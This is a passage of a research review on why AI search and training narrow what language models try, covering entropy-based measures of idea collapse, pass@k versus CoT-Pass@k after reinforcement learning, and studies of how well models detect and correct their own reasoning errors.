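Simply counting principles would miss some narrowing, because a principle that appears once would count as much as one that appears 49 times. Ran and colleagues therefore use an effective count based on entropy. If πₚ is the share of the best candidates that use principle p, then

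N_eff = exp(−Σ πₚ ln πₚ).

If 50 candidates split evenly between two principles, the effective count is 2. If they split 49 to 1, the shares are 0.98 and 0.02, the entropy is about 0.098, and the effective count is e^0.098, or about 1.1.

Ran and colleagues applied this test to designing molecules, writing programs for graphics chips, and choosing a few members of a network whose behaviour tracks the whole network's. The models were mainly GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B. Of 161 runs, 78.3% showed at least limited support for collapse and 55.3% strong support. The 55.3% figure is the better estimate of how often ideas narrowed, because a run can count as limited support with only a gap and a plateau.

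In the molecule runs with the four main models, the effective number of core structures among the best 50 molecules fell from around 40 to between 1.2 and 2.6. In the chip programs, the average effective count ended between 1.03 and 1.14, although the source code still varied a good deal with three of the four models.

The chip results suggest that the search itself settles on one principle, rather than still trying others that score too low to appear among the best candidates. At the standard thresholds, 49 of 82 runs showed all three signs when Ran and colleagues looked at the ten fastest working programs, and 46 did when they looked at the 20 most recent. The number depends more on how a plateau is defined, and drops to 36 if half the budget has to remain instead of 30%.

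### How an exact score can discourage a good idea

The chip experiments also suggest why a reliable score doesn't prevent collapse. In 80 runs, the four main models introduced a new principle 186 times after starting with another. If the first program using the new principle beat the current best, the model usually wrote dozens more of that kind, but if it was slower, the model wrote only a handful.

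The score was accurate in both cases, but it measured the program rather than the principle behind it. A rough first version of a good idea can easily score lower than a polished version of a worse one. The principle behind the expert's program appeared 18 times, and in 16 of those cases the first version was slower than the current best. In 11 of the 18, the principle later led to the fastest program of the run. Ran and colleagues point out that this is only an association, since a model may also drop an idea for other reasons.

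Noisy test scores can also lead a search to use its remaining budget refining a design that scored well only by luck. In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 direct a search for better designs of robot-control software. One design succeeded in 43%, 32% and 41% of episodes in three tests on the same set. Another gained 4 percentage points during the search but lost 9 on new episodes.

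### Why more variety helped little

People often respond to a stuck search by making the proposals more varied. Ran and colleagues tried this in 65 molecule runs, using a higher temperature, more proposals unrelated to earlier molecules, web search, or several models together. Even so, 73.8% of the runs showed evidence of collapse, and 53.8% showed strong evidence. The average best score was 4.03 without these changes, 4.09 with the higher temperature, 4.11 with web search and 4.17 with two models. A system that combined several models with reinforcement learning did best, at 4.29. The best known molecule scores 4.70, and only four of the 65 runs scored above 4.6.

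All of these methods widen the range of proposals, but the search still keeps the highest-scoring candidates and builds on them. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash worked together, about 64% of their molecules were distinct, compared with 27% in ordinary runs, but the effective number of core structures among their best 50 was still only 1.3. Raising the temperature still samples from the same learned probabilities, which training may have narrowed, and a web search can only find answers that have been published.

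Suggesting a better idea helped some models but not others. Ran and colleagues told each model the principle behind the best known molecules after it had used 40% of its budget. DeepSeek's average best score rose from 4.00 to 4.70, matching the best known molecule, and Sonnet's rose from 3.98 to 4.49. GPT-5.4 and Qwen didn't improve.

The results for chip programs were worse. Naming the expert's strategy at the start made 14 of 46 runs faster and 21 slower. A general warning against settling too early did better, with 28 of 48 runs faster and 12 slower. Turning a named strategy into a fast program was evidently a separate problem.

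### What an agent remembers

Memory can narrow a search as well. In *APEX*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed Gemini 3 Flash in a maze of five by five rooms, where it could see only the current room and its exits. It had 20 attempts of ten steps each. One version started fresh every time, while another used Reflexion, in which it wrote notes after each attempt and read them before the next. The version with notes learned to reach a reward of 40 reliably but never found the room worth 80, which the version without memory sometimes reached.

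In most of the comparisons on three text-adventure games, the notes raised the average score but lowered the highest one. That would be a good trade for a customer-service agent, but it usually isn't for open-ended research, where one excellent solution is worth more than many decent ones.

Li and colleagues address this by recording what the agent hasn't tried. Their system keeps a map of milestones, such as finding a lantern, and the steps each one requires. From time to time, a model searches records of past attempts for available actions that the agent never pursued and adds them to the map. When the agent can choose between several milestones, it tries unvisited ones first. This system beat five alternatives on all nine games in the full test. On the game Deephome, it averaged 103.4 points over the last five attempts, compared with 56.8 for the next best method.

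The robot-software searches give similar but less clear evidence. Zhou and colleagues compared three search methods, which put an average of 60%, 43% and 38% of their attempts into a single type of edit. The method that averaged 38% recorded which types it had tried. The method that averaged 60% also reached the same score in six separate rounds. But no method did best on every system, and Zhou and colleagues caution that their records don't show which division of effort is best.

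*Iteris*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), uses a separate agent to look for alternatives. Before each round, this agent checks whether recent work has narrowed to small follow-ups and suggests other routes to the planning agent. The system runs on GPT-5.5 and helped to solve two open problems in computational mathematics, though experts repaired and reorganised the proofs. Chen and colleagues didn't report how the system performs without the extra agent.

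### Research projects without an exact score

Much research has no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for experiments. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as conference submissions and rejected both.

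One agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. After a quick test of the first gave some positive results, it ignored the other two and ended its exploration after five hours. The second agent considered six approaches and used small tests to rule them all out within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left, but it never resumed the search and instead wrote a paper arguing that no solution existed. Both agents could have started helpers that knew nothing about the failed work, but they rarely used them to start over. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget.

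Some of this may come from the set-up. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, so a negative result was an easy way to meet the requirement. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

They repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the new paper had many of the same weaknesses. However, that agent spent most of its money testing different hypotheses and ran out after about two days, so it doesn't seem to have settled too early. With so few projects, it's hard to say how common early settling is in this kind of research.

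### When refining one idea is the right choice

Staying with one idea can also work well. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, all using GPT-5.4, with 100 experiments per run. The simplest agent, Autoresearch, keeps a change if it raises the score and otherwise undoes it. Its average improvement was 0.192, on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst to the best possible result. The best of the more elaborate agents, which searches a tree of alternatives, reached 0.193. The other four scored between 0.132 and 0.178.

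Zou and colleagues think the outcome depends on how common improvements are. If 30% of small changes help, 20 failures in a row happen less than 0.1% of the time, and an agent that always builds on its best result will improve steadily. If only 1% help, 20 failures in a row happen 82% of the time, and the agent may do better by trying something quite different. When they divided the tasks this way, Autoresearch came first of seven agents where improvements were common and sixth where they were rare. They chose this division after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

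The seventh agent, their own, begins like Autoresearch and explores several branches once progress stops. It scored 0.208, but that lead is small given only three runs per task and large differences between runs on some tasks. Variety alone didn't help in these experiments, since the number of distinct kinds of solution a run tried had almost no correlation with its final result.

Switching when progress stops is harder in longer searches. Cai and colleagues first tried to start their remedy whenever a run reached a plateau, but 15 of 25 runs used up their budget before reaching one. Tiny improvements kept delaying the plateau even though the agent was still refining the same idea, so Cai and colleagues moved to a fixed schedule.

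A search may also plateau because there is little left to find. Ran and colleagues included a network problem with only 557,845 possible answers, which a computer can check in full. Runs on this problem also narrowed and stopped improving early, but their average best errors were within about 5% of the lowest possible. On a simple chip operation, the searches settled on one or two principles and produced programs that ran in less than half the time of the expert's. The 161 runs include neither task, so the 78.3% describes problems where a much better solution was known to exist.

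A new problem has no known solution to compare a result with, but comparing separate runs can partly substitute for one. If one run scores much higher than the others, the others had not reached the best possible score. If all the runs reach the same result, they may have found the best solution, or they may all have missed the same better one.

How much runs differ also depends on how hard the task is for the model. Cai and colleagues gave three small Qwen3.5 models logic puzzles with between 10 and 100,000 variables. Runs differed little on puzzles that were very easy or far too hard for a model, and most where it did about half as well as a specialised program. This is partly because scores near either end of a scale have less room to vary. The pattern still suggests that a stronger model will get stuck on harder tasks than the ones in these studies, none of which tested GPT-6 Astra.

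## Does training on correct answers narrow what a model tries?

An agent can narrow its search while it runs, but training may also limit what a model tries from the start. Reinforcement learning on final answers makes successful attempts more probable, which necessarily makes other attempts less probable. Some of those might have solved problems that the favoured approaches can't.

A common version of this training, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times, often eight, and compares the rewards within that group. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, which is 1 or 0, its advantage is

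Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

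An approach therefore has to appear in the model's own attempts before a reward can strengthen it. Suppose one approach works 90% of the time but the model tries it in only 2% of attempts. It will be missing from 85% of groups of eight attempts. Training on those groups can only teach the model to prefer one familiar approach to another, and the best familiar one may displace the rare one before the model has tried it many times. Researchers watch for this by tracking the entropy of the model's output during training. In entropy collapse, entropy drops so far that new attempts mostly repeat old ones.

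### One attempt or 256

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves one problem with probability 0.30 and another with probability 0.02. After training, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0. The average pass@k is then

base: 1 − (0.70ᵏ + 0.98ᵏ)/2, trained: (1 − 0.10ᵏ)/2.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 41.9% | 50.0% |
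| 7 | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 86.3% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

The trained model has better coverage (the share of problems a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts) up to six attempts, and the base model has better coverage from seven onward. The trained model is therefore the better choice for someone who asks once and uses the answer, while the base model is better for someone with a program that can check 256 answers.

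In real experiments, an "unsolved" problem may only be one the model rarely solves. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 attempts in a row.

### Where the curves cross in practice

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models with one attempt per problem, but fewer with many attempts. They found this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their trained versions, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. The base models overtook the trained ones after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved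 about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it along the way. These are its results on competition problems that it had not seen in training:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, with little loss of coverage. The last 150 steps raised the score with one attempt by 1.2 points but lowered the score with 256 attempts by 2.7 points.

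The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. On AIME 2024, a Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In one part of a programming test, a trained model solved 20 problems, and its starting model had solved all but one of them. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in their base models. As further evidence, they show that a base model gives its trained version's solutions a high probability, though they checked this on only two problems.

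Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Raising a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its coverage slightly, but coverage stayed below the base model's. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, raised coverage above the base model's. A small model can evidently learn to solve more problems if its training includes solutions it can learn from.

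### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, so a high score at 1,024 attempts is weak evidence of reasoning.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) base their reply to Yue and colleagues on this weakness. In one of their examples, a rhombus lies on a hyperbola and its diagonals cross at the origin. The base model assumes the rhombus is a square, puts the crossing point somewhere else, and still arrives at the correct answer, 480.

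Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if its answer is correct and a judge also approves its reasoning. With n attempts, of which d pass both tests, it is

CoT-Pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include none that pass. This can change the outcome of the two-problem example. If the base model's 2% success on the second problem came entirely from lucky guesses, its score at 256 attempts would fall from 99.7% to 50%, level with the trained model's, and the curves would never cross.

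Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The lead was larger on the 2025 problems, which the base model can't have seen in training. The lead was less clear on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

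They also explain why rewarding answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of attempts reason validly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest reason badly and reach it 10% of the time. Valid attempts then earn an average reward of 0.9 and invalid ones 0.1, compared with 0.26 overall, so training favours valid reasoning although nobody grades the steps. The argument fails if a false belief leads to the right answer more often than sound reasoning does. It also stops applying once every attempt in a group is correct. In their training run, the judge still found faults in about 30% of the correct solutions to a typical problem that the model had learned to answer almost every time.

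The programming results don't depend on a judge, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which was trained with reinforcement learning after distillation, beat its distilled starting model on most versions of a programming test at up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with other programming models, so the training recipe seems to matter. In mathematics, though, Wen and colleagues found no clear gain with many attempts when training began from a distilled model, even with their own metric.

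Yue and colleagues had also checked some reasoning by hand. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that their base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. So did five of the six hardest AIME 2024 problems, excluding one unclear case. Lucky guesses therefore don't account for everything the base model solved, but the samples are too small to settle how much guessing adds on hard problems.

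### How well does the judge read?

The judge in CoT-Pass@K was an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that gave three verdicts on each solution. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) inserted errors into 720 correct solutions and tested this judge and two larger models on them. The table shows how often each judge accepted the altered solutions by majority verdict.

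| Version of the solution | Original judge | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| One number changed mid-solution | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Only the final answer changed | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| Same wrong answer used throughout | 62% | 54% | 25% |

None of the judges reacted to the changed number. The two larger ones mostly rejected a wrong final answer, but they accepted it more often when the reasoning contained the same wrong value. They seem to have mainly checked whether the reasoning and the answer agreed.

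This doesn't refute the reply by Wen and colleagues. A single altered number is a much subtler fault than treating a rhombus as a square, and Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check whether each altered number affected later steps. A lenient judge should also help the base model most at large k, since one wrongly approved attempt in 1,024 is enough to count a problem as solved. Missed errors would tend to hide the trained model's lead. A more serious risk is that the judge rejected valid but untidy reasoning from the base model. Wen and colleagues checked some rejections by hand and agreed with the judge, but they call relying on a model as judge a key limitation.

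The choice between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k also matters less for newer models. At 64 attempts, Taşaltı and colleagues found an average gap of 19.7 points between the two metrics for Qwen2.5 models, but only 4.1 points for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models of up to 9 billion parameters. The length limit had a far larger effect. When they let two Qwen3.5 models write up to about 65,000 tokens on AIME problems, pass@64 rose from 40.0% to 96.7%. Some apparent gaps in coverage may just mean that a model reached its length limit.

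### Practising what the model can already do

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trace much of the lost coverage to practice on problems the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or almost exactly 1. More practice on that problem can make the model more reliable but can barely improve coverage, and it still shifts probability towards the usual solutions.

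Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, the average share of problems it solved in one attempt (pass@1) on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number, so a fall in total coverage can hide real gains.

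To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO gets no training signal from these problems, but their version gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group mean, which makes the model less likely to repeat those answers. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on the harder tests.

Their full method gives a problem with no successes in eight attempts about three times the weight of one with a single success, and it ignores problems with four or more successes. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the base model solved 16 (53.3%) within 256 attempts, the GRPO model 14 (46.7%) and theirs 19 (63.3%). On three larger tests, their model matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point. It was usually a little less accurate than the GRPO model at one attempt. Stopping after five passes is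 simpler and recovered much of the lost coverage.

### Choices that the training data doesn't explain

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* describes the same loss in models that learned by imitating written solutions rather than from rewards. In one task, two chains of definitions start from the same point, and only one leads to the variable in the question. The training solutions followed the correct chain without showing how to choose it. As models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters trained on these solutions, pass@1 kept rising, while pass@k at large k rose and then fell. The models also became very confident in their choice of chain, even when it was wrong.

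Adding one line that explained the choice prevented the loss. The smaller model's pass@32 then stayed at 0.99 or above through 16 passes over the data. The pattern was the same in a check with reinforcement learning, where coverage shrank only when the solutions contained an unexplained choice.

Variety in the training data helped only when each problem had varied solutions. In another experiment, half the training solutions used ordinary language and half used code. Coverage held up well when every problem appeared with both kinds of solution, but fell sharply when each problem had only one kind, even though the overall mix was the same.

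The paper's remedy, which needs no retraining, is to pick the first token of each attempt at random from the eight most probable ones and let the model continue. This recovered much of the lost coverage, which suggests that training had made the other approaches unlikely but had not removed them. But in the models with the most training, a higher temperature did nearly as well. After eight passes, the smaller model's pass@8 was 0.73 with varied first tokens and 0.72 at a temperature of 1.3.

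### Rolling back a collapse

Entropy normally falls as a model learns, so a fall alone doesn't mean training has gone wrong. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count training as collapsed only if entropy keeps falling after the reward has stopped improving. Their remedy is to return to the last copy of the model saved before the collapse and resume with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the output varied. They don't use a strong bonus from the start because early training already has plenty of variety, and more could stop the model from building on its first successes.

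They used the rollback once, at step 20, while training a 9-billion-parameter research agent with web tools. The agent's test score improved afterwards, but by then it could also make more tool calls, so the improvement can't be credited to the rollback alone.

### Training that reaches new problems

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that training a model for 2,000 more steps after it seemed to have stopped learning raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. But on 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had learned to solve through reinforcement learning, its base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. On these easy problems, training had made the model more reliable but hadn't enabled it to solve any that the base model couldn't.

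ProRL (2025) argues that prolonged training lets a model solve problems that the base model fails even after many attempts. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) contrasts this with the argument that training on a model's own attempts can't make a solution more likely if the model has zero probability of producing it. In practice, a very small probability has much the same effect. With eight attempts in each of 20 passes, a solution that appears once in 100,000 attempts has about a 0.16% chance of appearing.

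The choice of training problems can help limit this narrowing. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens what a model already does well but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its ability. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports that the amount of training needed grows with reasoning depth as a power law, and that a carefully designed sequence of problems makes training more efficient and more stable.

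In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they measured which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond its limit, and then applied reinforcement learning to problems in a suitable range of difficulty. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, average pass@256, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions gave the models outside information, so Cai and colleagues haven't shown that rewards alone would raise pass@256 that much.

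## Can a model find the errors in its own work?

Solving a problem in one of 256 attempts helps only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. An unaided model has to judge this itself, and it makes a similar judgment within each attempt when it decides whether to keep or rework a line of reasoning. Researchers call revising an answer with no feedback except the model's own "intrinsic self-correction". How well it works depends on the task, how often the first answer is already right, and whether the model's training rewarded it for judging its own work accurately.

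### Noticing, locating and repairing

The solution to the algebra problem used a misremembered theorem, gave the product of the roots as −4, and got 44. Noticing the error means judging that 44 is wrong. Locating it means tracing it to the −4 rather than to the sum or the final arithmetic. Repairing it means changing −4 to 4 and carrying the change through to get 28. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, solving the equation numerically shows that 44 is wrong, but not which line is wrong.

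Early evidence suggested that models could repair mistakes more easily than they could find them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 chains of thought on simple tasks and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one, the model dropped a word halfway through sorting four words alphabetically. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none in 52.9% of cases. People without special training agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were. When the researchers supplied the location, the model could often repair the mistake, and it made few correct answers wrong.

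Researchers now often score noticing that a proof contains an error separately from locating the error. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses "binary accuracy" for telling valid proofs from invalid ones, and "exact accuracy" for also naming the first step that makes a proof unreliable. Even strong models can have very different scores on the two measures. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models judge 888 university-level mathematics proofs written by other models and marked by experts. The table gives percentages for four of the eleven models.

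| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its reason didn't match the experts' about a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote better undergraduate proofs than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, yet it approved 62% of the invalid ones, so skill at writing proofs doesn't guarantee skill at rejecting invalid ones. These rates, which predate GPT-6 Astra, probably overstate how often the models miss errors in ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which an automatic verifier gave inconsistent verdicts.

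### Why a checker shares the writer's mistakes

A model checking its own work is much better at catching chance errors than errors caused by false beliefs, because the same parameters produce both the work and the check. Suppose a model gets a step wrong 10% of the time by chance. If it derives the step again after making the error, it gets the right result 90% of the time, and the disagreement exposes the error. Now suppose it has learned a false rule and gets the step wrong 90% of the time. A second derivation will usually agree with the first, so the model will catch the error only about 10% of the time.

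Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the effect with what they call verifier gain:

gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct).

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, then 54 of every 74 accepted answers are correct, or 73%, a gain of 13 points. If the verifier accepts 90% of the wrong answers too, the gain is zero.

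Across 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, checking helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when it checked those of a different model family. It helped less when the two models' answers were more alike. Models that were better at solving problems also tended to accept more of their own wrong answers. One reason may be that they had already checked their work and removed the errors they could recognise, so a second check would mostly leave the ones they couldn't. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

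A lenient verifier would also accept many of its own errors because it accepts many errors of any kind. *Verification Mirage* (2026) controlled for this by having six models judge the same wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model accepted its own errors more readily than those of the other five, even after a statistical adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were. This could be because a model has the same blind spots when answering and checking, or because it prefers a familiar style. Using a different model as the verifier only partly helps, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer.

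### The 2023 result

Several papers from 2023 reported that models improved their reasoning by reviewing it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated some of these experiments and found that the gains depended on the answer key. The earlier software had compared each answer with the key and stopped the review as soon as the answer was right. The table shows accuracy with and without the key.

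| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews guided by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The answer key identified the model's wrong answers and kept it from revising right ones. That alone can raise scores substantially on multiple-choice questions. The common-sense questions have five options each, so someone who started at 75.8% and guessed blindly among the remaining options whenever an answer was wrong according to the key would reach 87.9% after two rounds. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, so its reviews may have added very little beyond what blind guessing would achieve.

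When GPT-3.5 reviewed its mathematics answers without the answer key, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues also found that reviews did worse than voting when both used the same number of responses. A debate among copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate responses scored 88.2%. An earlier paper had given the model clearer instructions for the review than for the first answer. With clear instructions from the start, the first answers scored 81.8% and the reviewed ones 75.1%.

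GPT-4 was tested on samples of 200 questions, so changes of two or three points in its results could be due to chance. None of these models was a reasoning model, so the "yet" in the title is a fair qualification.

### What reasoning models do after their first answer

Reasoning models check their work unprompted, but most checks they make after reaching an answer leave it unchanged. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five mathematics tests, collecting 3,427 chains of thought from each model. They used another language model to find each candidate answer in a chain, and counted the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. Usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The final answers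 were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first candidates.

These percentages make reflection look weaker than it is, because a right first answer leaves nothing to correct. If 85% of first candidates are right and 87.5% of final answers are, reflection has reduced errors by a sixth, even though nearly all the reflections confirmed the existing answer. The method also doesn't count corrections made before the first candidate appears, such as when a model catches a sign error halfway through a derivation. The result therefore applies to double-checking a finished answer, not to self-correction in general.

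Reflective text may be more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on reasoning chains cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth. Models trained on the longest chains scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and reflection after the first answer contributed only 0.3 points.

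In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found that models' checks after an answer were mostly shallow. Models reviewed their steps but rarely examined the cause of an error or whether to change their approach. Prompting for this deeper reflection fixed 43 of 62 cases in which self-correction had failed. All 62 had wrong answers to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would make wrong.

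*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) also tested reflection, but on a task with no single right answer. Eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to write trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and one correct answer, and couldn't copy a published test item. Software showed each model which of its four questions had failed. The model then explained the failures, wrote itself advice and tried again.

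The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But 85% of the second attempts that failed did so in the same way as the first attempt. A few kinds of failure were so common that about 75% would have matched by chance, so the tendency to repeat mistakes is real but smaller than the 85% suggests.

The pass rates suggest that some of the improvement came simply from trying again. When models had to invent questions, about 13% of the failed ones passed on a second attempt, compared with 17% of questions the first time. When they only had to find existing trick questions, second attempts did better, with 44% passing compared with 29% the first time. In one of these runs, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads and stated that it wasn't part of the test. It was, and after reflecting the model chose it again for the same reason. Models can list the published questions when asked, so o4-mini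 probably had the knowledge it needed and didn't use it in either attempt. (Other language models graded the questions, and they agreed only moderately with human graders.)

### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models fail to correct errors that they can recognise. Each test placed the same error in the user's message in one version and in the model's own unfinished response in the other. One model corrected a user who gave 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, but stopped without correcting the error when its own response already contained that answer.

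Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the error in the model's own text) / (accuracy after the error in the user's text).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is in its own work instead of the user's text. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's text but only 28% of those in its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, with no further training.

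The likely cause is the models' training data. The typical response in standard collections of example conversations contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while the typical response in collections written by reasoning models contains between 30 and 170. Training a model on just 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

This explains only a small part of why models miss their own errors. Inserted errors may be unusually easy to catch, so Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They missed the rest even when the errors appeared to be the user's, so either they lacked the knowledge to catch them or something else prevented it.

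*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for small reasoning models. These models often reached the right final answer despite an inserted arithmetic error, but when their own reasoning had led to a wrong conclusion, their final answer was right at most 11% of the time. Part of that difference arises because models make their own errors mostly on problems that are hard for them.

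### When a correction only repairs the format

Some apparent corrections don't change the model's reasoning. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and 12 of its responses reach the length limit before stating an answer, so the grading program marks them wrong. When the model reviews its work, it has room to finish, and nine of the 12 responses end with a correct answer. Accuracy rises by 9 points, although the model may have found no errors.

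Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separate such cases from real changes of answer:

total change = change where both answers are readable + gain from newly readable answers − loss from newly unreadable ones.

They mainly tested models of 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. In the 12 combinations of model and task where a meaningful share of answers was unreadable, formatting had a larger effect than changes of answer. The same model could seem to do better or worse after reviewing its work, depending on the prompt, while the first term in the formula stayed small. They also had the models state a readable answer based on the reasoning already written, which typically removed 71% of the difference between the apparent effect and the effect on readable answers.

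Two much larger models appeared to gain up to 27.5 points, but all of the gains came from formatting, and this part of the study was small. Only the smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, commonly changed their actual answers, and the changes often made the answers worse. The study doesn't show that formatting caused the losses in 2023, but any study of self-correction needs to rule it out.

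### When to accept a revision

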